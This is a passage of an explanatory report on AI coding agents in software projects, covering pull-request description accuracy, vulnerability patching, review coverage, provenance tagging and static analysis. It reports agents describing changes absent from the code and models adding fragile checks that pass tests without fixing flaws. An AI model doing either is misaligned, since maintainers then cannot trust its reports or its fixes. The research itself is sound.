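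If nobody worked out why a bug happened, the agent's description of its fix may be the only explanation the project ever gets. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests in AIDev with the code. They scored each description from 0 to 1:

score = 0.3 × (its length suits the size of the change) + 0.4 × (the types of file it mentions are the ones that changed) + 0.3 × (its wording suits the type of task)

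The researchers counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 such mismatches, or 1.7% of the total. The rate for bug fixes was 2.1%. They also read 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions and found that 45% claimed changes that weren't in the code and 22% left out important ones.

Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions, and maintainers merged only 3.4% of those pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Many of the mismatched pull requests were therefore probably unfinished drafts rather than finished work with false descriptions. That would also help explain why maintainers merged 28% of all mismatched pull requests but 80% of the rest.

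The score doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct. An assistant could describe the blocked-accounts fix as "handle a missing file" and score well, even though the code also hides every other failure.

Agents' descriptions match their code about as closely as people's do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people, using language models to measure how similar each description was to the code. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people on one model, and 0.83 and 0.78 on another. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents scored slightly higher than people on commit messages (0.72 against 0.68) and slightly lower on summaries of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88).

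A description that only restates the change should still get a high similarity score, so a high score doesn't show that the description gives a reason. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) found that developers value statements of purpose and explanations of code because these preserve the reasons for a change. According to *Lore* (2026), an agent's commit message typically only summarizes what changed, which a reader could learn from the code itself.

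The measurements only partly support that complaint. Rabbi and colleagues used a trained classifier to check 2,823 commit messages from the security pull requests in their sample, and 70.4% stated both what had changed and why. The share ranged from 31.3% for Codex to 79.5% for Devin. They cite an earlier study in which about 56% of commit messages included both. Agents may therefore give reasons more often than people do, though the two studies covered different projects.

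The classifier checks whether a message gives a reason, not whether the reason is right or sufficient. "Prevent a crash at login" would probably count as a reason for the blocked-accounts fix, but it doesn't explain why an empty list is safe. Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel published a plan for a more direct test in June 2026, before they had results, in *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests*. They will compare what people, bots and agents write about security in pull requests with scans of the code before and after the changes.

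### Finding and fixing vulnerabilities at scale

AI companies have also started large programmes to find vulnerabilities in widely used software and get them fixed, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing. After seven months, the project had led to fixes for 217 of the thousands of vulnerabilities reported, according to a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, cited in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most about 11% were fixed.

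The count covers all fixed vulnerabilities, regardless of who fixed them, so the low share doesn't show that AI writes bad fixes. Some reports may have been wrong, and maintainers may not have got to others yet.

GitHub and Microsoft put more work into checking findings before reporting them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot called Codename MDASH, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports. The companies sent these privately to six open-source projects. Neither the 99 nor Garrity's 217 measures how many fixes a model wrote, or how many of those fixes maintainers later had to undo.

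Maintainers would have less to do if models could also write reliable fixes. To test this, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, which sells a password manager, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious, complex vulnerabilities with CVEs. Their research, reported in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, began in May 2026. In some runs the model had one attempt, and in others it could use feedback from a checking tool or explore freely. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved.

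Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests but did not fix the underlying cause. Sometimes they fixed the vulnerability but subtly changed what the program did.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add vulnerabilities or hide existing ones than to fix known ones. That is a broad claim to base on six vulnerabilities chosen partly for their complexity, especially since the researchers deliberately gave the models incomplete or incorrect information in some runs. Simpler flaws, such as SQL injection, may be much easier to repair. The researchers still consider models useful for fixing vulnerabilities at scale, provided the models are tightly constrained and overseen by engineers who know the code.

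## Code review of AI-written changes

In code review, someone reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. If an agent wrote the change and the developer who requested it only checked that it worked, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely.

### What a quick approval achieves

Catching defects is the best-known purpose of review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists several others from earlier research, including spreading knowledge of the code, helping newcomers settle in and controlling what enters the project. Review also makes a second person accountable for the change.

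A quick review can still catch some defects. An experienced maintainer might notice the missing path check in the invoice function within a minute, because it is a familiar mistake. They would probably miss the problem with the blocked-accounts fix, because catching it requires knowing what the file is for. Someone who approves a change without reading it learns little more than that it exists, and the approval mainly records who signed off.

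Even the approver's name may reveal little about how a change was reviewed. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup that began requiring approval from an account other than the author's. Of the 360 approvals in that phase, 101 came from the lead account, and coding-agent sessions submitted 88 of those. In another case, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The platform recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

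### Who reviews agents' work

Agarwal and colleagues collected the pull request histories of 2,860 GitHub repositories that had both agent and human contributions, up to February 2026. They worked out who had taken part in reviewing the merged pull requests in the average project:

| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
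| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who invoked the agent counts as the author, someone besides the author took part in about 25% of agents' pull requests, compared with 48% of human ones. Counting the agent as the author makes that developer an independent reviewer and raises the agents' figure to about 65%. That seems too generous, because the developer wants the change finished and may not have read it. If the developer reads it carefully, one person understands the code, as when a programmer writes and merges a change alone.

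Review of agents' work has become more common. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review, but by February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests written by people. Most of the change seems to come from more pull requests getting any review, not from more people joining each review. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more projects review agents' work while each reviewer becomes less careful.

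Older figures on human review look worse. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in the smaller part of AIDev, which ends in August 2025. It found no recorded review for 61.4% and only AI reviewers for another 22.7%. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

Much of this has to do with the projects rather than with AI. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in 30.1% of the 9,616 agent pull requests and 30.8% of the 5,574 human ones. But about a quarter of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% on human ones. Excluding those and other commands to automated systems, people left about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. These counts still include remarks such as "lgtm"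 (looks good to me).

A reviewer can also read a change without commenting on it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests, of which 288 (79.1%) had no visible feedback that led to changes and no corrections by a reviewer. People had visibly intervened in 29 of the 49 pull requests by Copilot but only one of the 167 by Codex. Codex users may settle problems inside the tool before they open a pull request, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

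### Acceptance and speed

Acceptance rates depend heavily on the projects and the agent. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests. The sample contained 567 pull requests from 157 projects, according to *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026). Of the accepted pull requests, 54.9% were merged as a single commit, without revisions. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that the acceptance rate was lower than for human pull requests from the same developers and projects.

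*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a much larger gap in merge rates in five repositories where the same maintainers handled pull requests from both agents and humans. They merged 41% of the agents' pull requests, almost all from Devin, and 80% of the human ones.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone else | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |

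The study attributes the gap in merge rates to the approval step, but its own figures suggest that approval explains less than half of it. Pull requests that were both approved and merged make up about 33% of the agents' total and 51% of the human total, a difference of 18 percentage points. The other 21 points come from changes merged without approval, and in the human cases the author usually merged them. Much of the human advantage therefore came from people being able to skip approval, not from reviewers preferring their code.

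Agents' changes are usually merged faster than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge agents' changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's changes rose from about five hours to eight. *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, however, found similar review times for both.

Studies also disagree about how much discussion agents' changes get. In Agarwal's data, 50.2% of agents' changes had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports more comments on agents' pull requests than on human ones, but the differences were negligible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people had 11.8% more rounds of discussion about AI-written code than about human-written code.

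These results may conflict less than they seem. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests tend either to be merged at once or to go back and forth with reviewers and fail. The quick merges lower the median time, while the long, failed exchanges raise the average number of comments.

### Larger changes and limited time

Larger AI changes don't seem to get less review in total. *Early-Stage Prediction* found that they attract more reviews and comments, and a study by Destefanis and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found that they are less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. Neither result shows whether larger changes get less review per line, as they would if a change ten times as long drew only three times as many comments.

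Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that AI-introduced defects last longer and spread further "when review is shallow". This is plausible but not yet established, because the abstract gives no figures for it and their labels come from the same unreliable detector as their other results.

A simple calculation shows why reviewers' time matters. Assume that a team has four reviewers who each spend five hours a week on review, a total of 1,200 minutes, and that the average change has 200 lines:

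minutes per change = 1,200 / changes per week

| Changes per week | Minutes per change | Seconds per line |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 9 |
| 100 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 240 | 5 | 1.5 |

The starting point of 40 is also an assumption. The other two rows use growth rates derived from GitHub's figures for March to September 2026, roughly 2.5-fold for all pull requests and sixfold for those drafted by agents. Few projects will have grown at exactly those rates, but no reviewer could work out why code is written the way it is at a second and a half per line.

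At the fintech startup, reviewers gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything. If we again assume they spent two hours a day on review, each approval got about 18 minutes. They asked for changes on 18 of 344 pull requests (5.2%), up from 12 of 442 (2.7%) before the new rule.

Teams can also choose which changes to review. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewers who skip half the changes can spend twice as long on each of the others. Skipping a test is riskier if the same agent also wrote the fix it checks, even though tests look safe to skip.

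Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that the reviewer left because of the volume of poor AI-written patches and a shortage of people to review them.

### What projects ask of contributors

Many projects have responded by writing rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds (67.3%) require a person to be closely involved, for example by reviewing, testing or explaining the code, and 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use.

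The rules are new. Of 92 policies kept in files of their own, projects created eight in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and they have already revised about half. The wording varies widely:

| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
| Zig, a programming language | "Strict No LLM / No AI Policy" |
| NLnet Labs | "No output of LLMs in code or documentation" |
| Deno, which runs JavaScript | "you must disclose this in your PR description" |
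| PostHog | "Understand your code, test it, and be ready to explain" |
| Mastodon, a social network | The human contributor is "the sole party responsible for the contribution" |
| Gemini Voyager | "You do not need to fully understand every line of code" |

The Linux kernel project has one of the more detailed rules requiring contributors to understand the code they submit. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* expects contributors "to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit". If they can't, they should not submit the change, and maintainers may reject it without a detailed review. Maintainers can also ask for extra testing, give the change a lower priority, or question the contributor until they are sure that person understands the code. The project's change log (Linux kernel documentation, 2026) dates this text to 20 January 2026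 and describes it as a clarification of long-standing expectations. A separate page of the documentation, *AI Coding Assistants*, makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code and forbids AI agents from signing off on a change.

Linux kernel maintainers have decided to drop the "Assisted-by" tag, which the project began asking contributors to add to AI-assisted commits earlier in 2026. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 had the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report that the maintainers still want contributors to describe their AI use in the message that accompanies a patch. Linus Torvalds, who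 leads the project, argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use.

That 10% is some of the only evidence on whether people follow these policies, and it isn't encouraging. Nobody seems to have measured whether requiring contributors to understand their changes reduces defects. Such a rule is also harder to enforce than one requiring a tag. A reviewer can ask why a timeout is three seconds, but the contributor can paste the question into a chatbot and send back the answer. This may be one reason why 78 of the 281 policies (27.8%) ban AI from comments and discussions, including many that allow it in code. The policy of Nix, a package manager, reads, "Human communication must remain human."

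Other rules mainly protect reviewers' time. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, including 91 that involved closing pull requests with little or no review and 39 that involved banning or blocking users. Maintainers can take these steps without proving that AI wrote a contribution, though they will probably lose some good contributions. The policies do little about maintainers who merge their own agents' work without reading it.

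### AI reviewers

Another response is to have a model review the change and post comments, which is already common. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues compared pull requests written by agents with those written by people, AI tools were the only reviewers for more than half of the reviewed pull requests in each group.

A Google team built Sashiko, an AI reviewer used on the Linux kernel, to help maintainers catch bugs, according to the company's own account, *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026). In *Citation Needed* (2026), Tabba, who also works at Google, says that Sashiko finds real bugs but sometimes invents them in difficult parts of the kernel, such as by citing a hardware detail that doesn't exist. These reports are plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving them. Tabba argues that such a report is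 worse than a missed bug. That may be true of minor bugs, but it is hard to believe of a serious vulnerability. Neither source gives a false alarm rate that would help settle the question.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examines other AI reviewers, using data from 3,109 pull requests. Maintainers merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only an AI tool had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The researchers also scored what share of the comments were useful enough to act on in each of 98 unmerged pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed. The share was 30% or less in 60.2% of these pull requests.

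The low merge rate doesn't show that AI reviewers are worse at finding flaws. Maintainers may have ignored some pull requests that didn't interest them, leaving only the AI tool's comments and making a merge unlikely. The usefulness scores are more direct evidence of noise, but they come only from pull requests that failed. To find out what the tools miss, researchers would need to test them on changes with known flaws.

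Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots also matters. As a made-up example, suppose a model's code contains 100 flaws and a reviewer catches 60% of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 40 get through. If it shares the author's blind spots for half of them, it catches only 30, and 70 get through. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing reviewers built on the author's model with reviewers built on a different one.

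The indirect evidence is mixed. Models from different companies shared many flaws in Kordonsky's experiment, so using another company's model for review might help only partly. But models can often name a defence that they left out of their own code, so a model reviewing code may find a flaw that it would have introduced itself. The separate security review in Kabanov's tests helped, but only a little.

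People who use AI reviewers still have to judge what the tools report. One engineer at the fintech startup told the researchers, "I answer agent work with agent review", but also reported checking the findings again. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel's maintainers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings. If they keep only the findings that several models report, they should get fewer false alarms but could also discard a real flaw that only one model found.

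## Recording where code came from

Reviewers check a change once, when it arrives, but a record of where the code came from (its provenance) could help years later, for instance when someone discovers that a particular model often leaves out a certain check. Programmers who copied code from Stack Overflow were supposed to keep a simple record of this kind, but few did.

### Credit for forum snippets

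Stack Overflow's licence lets people reuse its code only if they credit the source. In *Usage and Attribution of Stack Overflow Code Snippets in GitHub Projects*, Baltes and Diehl (2018) measured how often people gave credit when pasting Java snippets into public projects. They counted any link to the question or answer as credit. They ran three searches because no single search finds every copy.

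| Search | Copies found | Copies with a link |
|---|---|---|
| The ten most-cited Java answers, in all public Java files | 4,198 | 402 (9.6%) |
| 222 snippets, in 2,313 popular projects | 297 | 70 (23.6%) |
| Exact copies of longer snippets, in 64,281 projects | 1,369 | 104 (7.6%) |

Baltes and Diehl conclude that programmers credit at most a quarter of the snippets they copy, but the true share is probably nearer a tenth. Their figure of 23.6% is inflated because somebody in the same 2,313 projects had already credited more than half of the 222 snippets. Among files with snippets from the 100 most-cited answers across GitHub, only 25 of 173 (14%) had a link.

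Programmers report crediting copied code more often than this. In a survey of 122 people, 40% said they had added a comment with a link the last time they copied a snippet, and another 9% said they had credited it some other way. About two-thirds of the developers in a second survey didn't know what the licence required. Until May 2018 the site's terms asked for a link to the question, the authors' names and links to their profiles, and none of the 100 references that Baltes and Diehl checked by hand included all of these.

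Most people ignored this even though it was a legal condition. Giving credit takes a little effort and mostly helps someone else, and nobody checks whether it was done. Labels that people have to add to AI-written code by hand have the same problems, so most people would probably skip them too. Labels that the tool adds automatically should work much better, unless someone turns them off.

### Labels on commits

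Many coding agents add co-author lines to their commits, and some commit from their own account or email address. Liu and colleagues found traces of 29 tools by searching for these signs.

To check their method, Liu and colleagues drew 100 labelled commits at random. One repository had disappeared, and the label was right in the other 99, so the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. But the two reviewers judged each commit by the same names, addresses and messages that the program had used. Their check shows that the program reads labels correctly, but it doesn't show that the assistant wrote every line in the commit. The researchers acknowledge that some labelled commits also contain human edits.

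The check also couldn't find unlabeled AI-written commits, because the sample had none. When people accept AI code in an editor or paste it from a chat, they usually sign the commit alone, so it has no label. Users can also switch off an agent's signature, and anyone who combines several commits into one can remove it. Some projects don't want the signature. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, requires contributors to disclose AI use but forbids them to name an AI as co-author in a commit.

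Nobody has a good estimate of how much AI-written code is unlabelled. Zhao's guess about how many cases the Vibe Security Radar misses implies that it finds only 10% to 20% of AI-caused vulnerabilities, though missing labels are only one reason for the shortfall.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

The Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" tag relies on contributors to disclose their use of AI, and few did at first. LWN, a Linux news site, counted 31 tagged commits in Linux 7.0 and thought it clear that many contributors were leaving the tag out. In July, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, counted 706 in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of all commits. By October, the share had reached about 10% for Linux 7.3. It may have risen because more contributors were using AI or because more of them were disclosing it.

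To work out what share of AI-assisted commits had a tag, one would need to know how much kernel developers really use AI. If AI assisted 42% of kernel commits, the share that professionals in Sonar's survey estimated for their own code, then

share of AI-assisted commits with a tag = 10% / 42% ≈ 24%

This share is close to Baltes and Diehl's upper limit for forum snippets, but the 42% is a guess based on other kinds of software. If kernel developers used AI for only 20% of their commits, half of the AI-assisted commits would have a tag.

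The tag originally named the agent and the exact version of the model. In a mailing-list thread titled *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet recalled two reasons for this. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw, the project could find the commits that might be affected. He couldn't say whether the information would ever prove useful for either purpose.

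Other maintainers disliked the detail. Christian Brauner complained that the kernel's history was turning into free advertising for AI companies. Theodore Ts'o, whom Chehab (2026) quotes in a related thread, pointed out that some developers use unreleased models whose names are confidential. Later that month, Corbet circulated a shorter version of the tag and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them. The Linux kernel documentation now specifies only "Assisted-by: LLM". That settles the complaint about advertising, but readers can no longer use the kernel's history to answer either of the questions Corbet described.

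Linuxiac reports that several prominent maintainers supported the plan to drop the tag altogether, though nobody had merged the change by 16 October. Reviewers would still see a description of AI use in the cover letter for a set of patches. But Git doesn't attach cover letters to the code, so someone who finds a flaw years later would have to search the mailing-list archive. LPAR, a personal blog, objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether an AI wrote the faulty code, though so many people left out the tag that nobody could reliably tell before either.

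### Logs of individual lines

A commit label covers the whole commit, even if the assistant wrote three lines of it and a person wrote three hundred. Several tools now record AI use line by line.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording where code came from. Each record lists the lines in a file that came from one conversation and labels them as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also include the model's name and version and a link to the conversation. To trace a line, a developer would use git blame to find the commit that last changed it, then look up the record for that commit.

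Suppose a developer had kept such a log for the blocked-accounts fix. Months later, a colleague who wondered why the function returned an empty list could see from the conversation that the only problem anyone had raised was a missing file on a new installation. The colleague would then know that nobody had considered the case where the file exists but the program can't read it. A commit label would have shown only that an AI had helped.

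These logs are easy to lose. Cursor doesn't specify where to store them or what should happen when someone merges or reorders commits. A record can include a hash, a short code computed from the text of the lines, to help find them after they move to another file, but changing a single character changes the hash. A link to a conversation on a company's server works only as long as the company keeps the conversation. *agent-trace CLI*, a program that follows the draft standard, keeps its logs on the developer's computer unless the developer chooses to share them.

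Git AI stores its records in Git notes, which attach information to a commit without changing it. Supported agents report which lines they wrote, and the tool links each line to the request that produced it. Git doesn't copy notes to other people's computers by default, so a team has to set up sharing. The records won't include code from agents that don't report their lines.

There don't seem to be any published figures on how many projects keep line-level logs. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) described "early interest" from teams that wanted to trace AI-written changes.

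### Bills of materials and build attestations

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the packages in a product and their versions. The product's maker usually generates it with a tool that reads the dependency files. When maintainers announce a flaw in a package, customers with an SBOM can check whether they have the affected version.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) works well for tracing flaws that spread by inheritance, but not those that spread by copying or regeneration. An SBOM might list a web framework, but it wouldn't normally list a function that someone pasted from a forum or accepted from an assistant, because that function is part of the product's own code. It can also miss a whole package that someone copied into the project by hand. An SBOM goes out of date whenever the dependencies change, unless the company generates a new one.

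A build attestation is a statement, written by the system that builds a program, of which commit it started from and how it built the result. In the best-known framework, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the system also signs the statement at the higher levels so that others can detect tampering. Users can then check that a download came from the published source. A program that an attacker had secretly swapped in would fail this check, but a program built from published source containing an assistant's vulnerable function would pass. The attestation also doesn't record who or what wrote the code in the commit.

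Together, these records could make it possible to trace a flaw much further than any one of them would alone. An SBOM links a product to a package, an attestation links the package to a commit, and a line-level log links the commit to a model. Tracing a flaw from product to model requires all three. If each record existed for half of all cases, independently of the others, all three would exist for one case in eight.

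### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In one common design, a secret rule splits the possible next tokens in half at each step, and the model is slightly more likely to choose a token from one of the halves. Anyone with the rule can count how many tokens come from that half. In ordinary text, about 50% should.

Code is a hard place to hide such a pattern, because the grammar of the language and the names already in the program often allow only one next token. In this invented example, a model writes 100 tokens and picks a preferred one 90% of the time whenever it has a free choice:

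| | Free choices | Preferred tokens expected | Chance of at least that many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 80 | 82 | less than one in a billion |
| Code | 20 | 58 | about 7% |

The prose clearly has a watermark, but the pattern in the code could easily be a coincidence. A longer piece of code would give a clearer result, but many functions are short, and later edits weaken the pattern. Wang and colleagues add that a watermark needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. It can't help with existing code, and fragments copied elsewhere are hard to trace. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

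Detectors can be used without developers' cooperation, even on old code. They examine features such as the code's structure and how predictable it is to a language model. Wang and colleagues ran seven detectors on code, all designed for ordinary text, and most either missed many AI-written files or wrongly flagged many human-written ones. Judging by their test results, their own combination of detectors still flags about 29% of human-written files. That error rate is too high for a detector's result to justify accusing a contributor or to replace a record made when the code was written.

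### What a good record would help with

The clearest use of these records is a recall. If researchers found that one version of a model often omitted the path check in file servers, maintainers with good records could list every file in which that version wrote code and check those first. Nobody seems to have published an example of this.

Links to Stack Overflow answers show that recording where code came from can work. *SOTorrent* (Baltes, Treude and Diehl, 2018) combines the full editing history of the forum's snippets with 6,035,737 links from 436,615 public GitHub repositories. When someone corrects an answer, researchers can use this data to look for files that may still contain the old version. They can't use it to find uncredited copies, which are the large majority.

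Labels can also help reviewers decide where to spend their time. In a thread titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, one kernel maintainer cared little about statistics but valued the tag as a signal of how to review a patch. However, reviewers may be less careful with untagged patches. If 42% of kernel commits really were AI-assisted and only 10% had a tag, more than a third of the untagged commits would be AI-assisted.

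When nobody can explain a piece of code, the original request may be the most useful part of the record. It shows what the person wanted at the time, which a model asked later could only guess. But the request may not explain much if the person pasted in an error message and wrote "fix this".

Records of this kind don't show that code is safe. Cursor says that Agent Trace isn't meant to judge the quality of AI contributions. It also doesn't track which training data influenced the output, so it couldn't have shown whether the chatbots' vulnerable file servers came from the example published in 2010. Nor does a label show that anyone understood the code. Pinchart (2026) quotes a kernel developer's list of more informative tags, which ends with a joke tag for when the model did "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". That tag would be the most useful for finding opaque code,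 but contributors are less likely to add it than any other.

### Objections to labelling

Some developers object that labels put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Kernel maintainers may give AI-assisted work a lower priority, so a contributor who hides the use of AI can get a faster review than one who admits it. Vlastimil Babka made this argument in July and concluded that the project should drop the tag and let maintainers use their own judgement about poor submissions. Laurent Pinchart replied that maintainers who discover hidden AI use will trust that contributor less. Stoakes (2026), who quotes both of them, had said the same to a contributor after seeing overwhelming evidence of poor AI-written patches, but others in the community disagreed with him. The risk of losing trust deters people only if they can get caught, and Babka notes that there is never definite proof.

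A rule that is easy to evade may still be worth having. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, defended the tag in July because it was already useful for many patches in his part of the kernel. If he suspected someone had left it out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them". By October he supported removing it. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* reports that Debian, another large open-source project, has made disclosure optional. The forum evidence suggests that optional disclosure will leave most AI-written code unlabelled. The number of tags is then a poor measure of AI use, but each tag can still help the person reviewing that patch.

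Privacy matters most for detailed logs, because a conversation with an assistant can contain customer data, passwords or a company's plans, which could be published with the code by accident. Git AI and agent-trace CLI address this by keeping records on the developer's computer first. But keeping a log more private makes it less useful to people outside the company. As a compromise, a team could publish only the model's version and the line numbers, which are enough for a recall, and keep the conversation internal.

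It is also unclear how much help from an AI should count. Another message in the July thread contrasts a patch that a model wrote in one attempt with one that a developer had a model write and then reviewed carefully. Both would get the same "Assisted-by: LLM" tag. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, showed that an agent can add a few words about what it did, such as "design, codegen, tests", with no effort from the contributor. Agent Trace's "mixed" category could end up covering most of a project if people and models routinely edit each other's work.

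Jeff Layton, who proposed removing the kernel's tag in July, argued that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. The best record depends on its purpose. A recall needs a permanent record of the model's version, while a reviewer needs a sentence or two about how the contributor used the model, and only until the review is over. The kernel's shortened tag was permanent but omitted the version, so it suited neither purpose well.

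### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the main law that requires records of software components. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and it came into force in December 2024 with duties that begin in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively using. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours.
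- From 11 December 2027, they must meet the Act's other requirements, which include drawing up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format.

The SBOM has to cover at least the top-level dependencies, the packages the product uses directly, so a company could comply with a list that leaves out most of the packages its product runs. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM, though the authorities can ask to see it. Open-source developers who don't sell their software are mostly exempt, but a company that builds their package into a product must take care that the package doesn't make the product less secure.

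None of these duties requires anyone to record whether an AI wrote the code. A manufacturer is responsible for a vulnerable function in its product whether an employee wrote it, pasted it from a forum or accepted it from an AI assistant. This responsibility gives companies a reason to check code from any of these sources, but not to record which source it came from.

Copyright law is another reason to keep records. Baltes and Diehl cite a US appeals court's ruling that the terms of an open-source licence, including attribution, are enforceable, so omitting credit for a forum snippet can be an infringement. For AI-written code, LPAR quotes guidance from the US Copyright Office that people who register a partly AI-generated work should claim only the parts that humans wrote. The blog's claim that without labels nobody could enforce the kernel's licence in the United States seems exaggerated,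 since people wrote much of the kernel long before assistants existed and the project's history shows when. It will be harder to show which parts of newer code a person wrote, and as LPAR acknowledges, the courts haven't settled how much that matters.

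## Static analysis of AI-written code

Static analysis tools, or scanners, can keep up with the volume of AI-written code far more easily than human reviewers can, but they report only the problems their rules cover.

### Matching patterns and following data

This is a simplified version of the invoice function in Python:

```python
def show_invoice(request):
    name = request.args["file"]
    path = INVOICE_FOLDER + "/" + name
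    return open(path).read()
```

The simplest kind of rule matches a pattern, such as any call to `open` whose file name isn't fixed text. The scanner parses the code into a tree of its parts, so spacing and variable names don't affect the match. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) describes two popular scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, that work roughly this way. Such a rule needs only a description of the dangerous call. It would flag the invoice function, but also a harmless function that opens one of three files listed inside the program.

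A data-flow rule instead follows the customer's text through the program. The text enters at `request.args`, passes through `name` and `path`, and reaches `open`. The scanner reports the function only if nothing along the way counts as a check. CodeQL can trace data this way. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), it turns the code into a database that includes information on how data moves, then runs queries on it.

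Data-flow rules must also specify where outside data enters, which operations are sensitive, and which functions make data safe. If a project reads requests through its own function that the rule doesn't list, the scanner may report nothing. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that CodeQL found only 3 of 50 known memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it. When the researchers supplied the names of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory, CodeQL found 28.

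A missing permission check is harder for a scanner to find. Suppose the programmer fixes the invoice function so that the path can't leave the folder. Any customer who can guess a file name can still read another customer's invoice. The same code would be fine for a folder of public brochures, so a scanner could find the flaw only if someone wrote a rule for this project, for example that every function returning an invoice must first check who owns it. The person writing that rule would already have to know what the project's permissions should be.

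### Misses and false alarms

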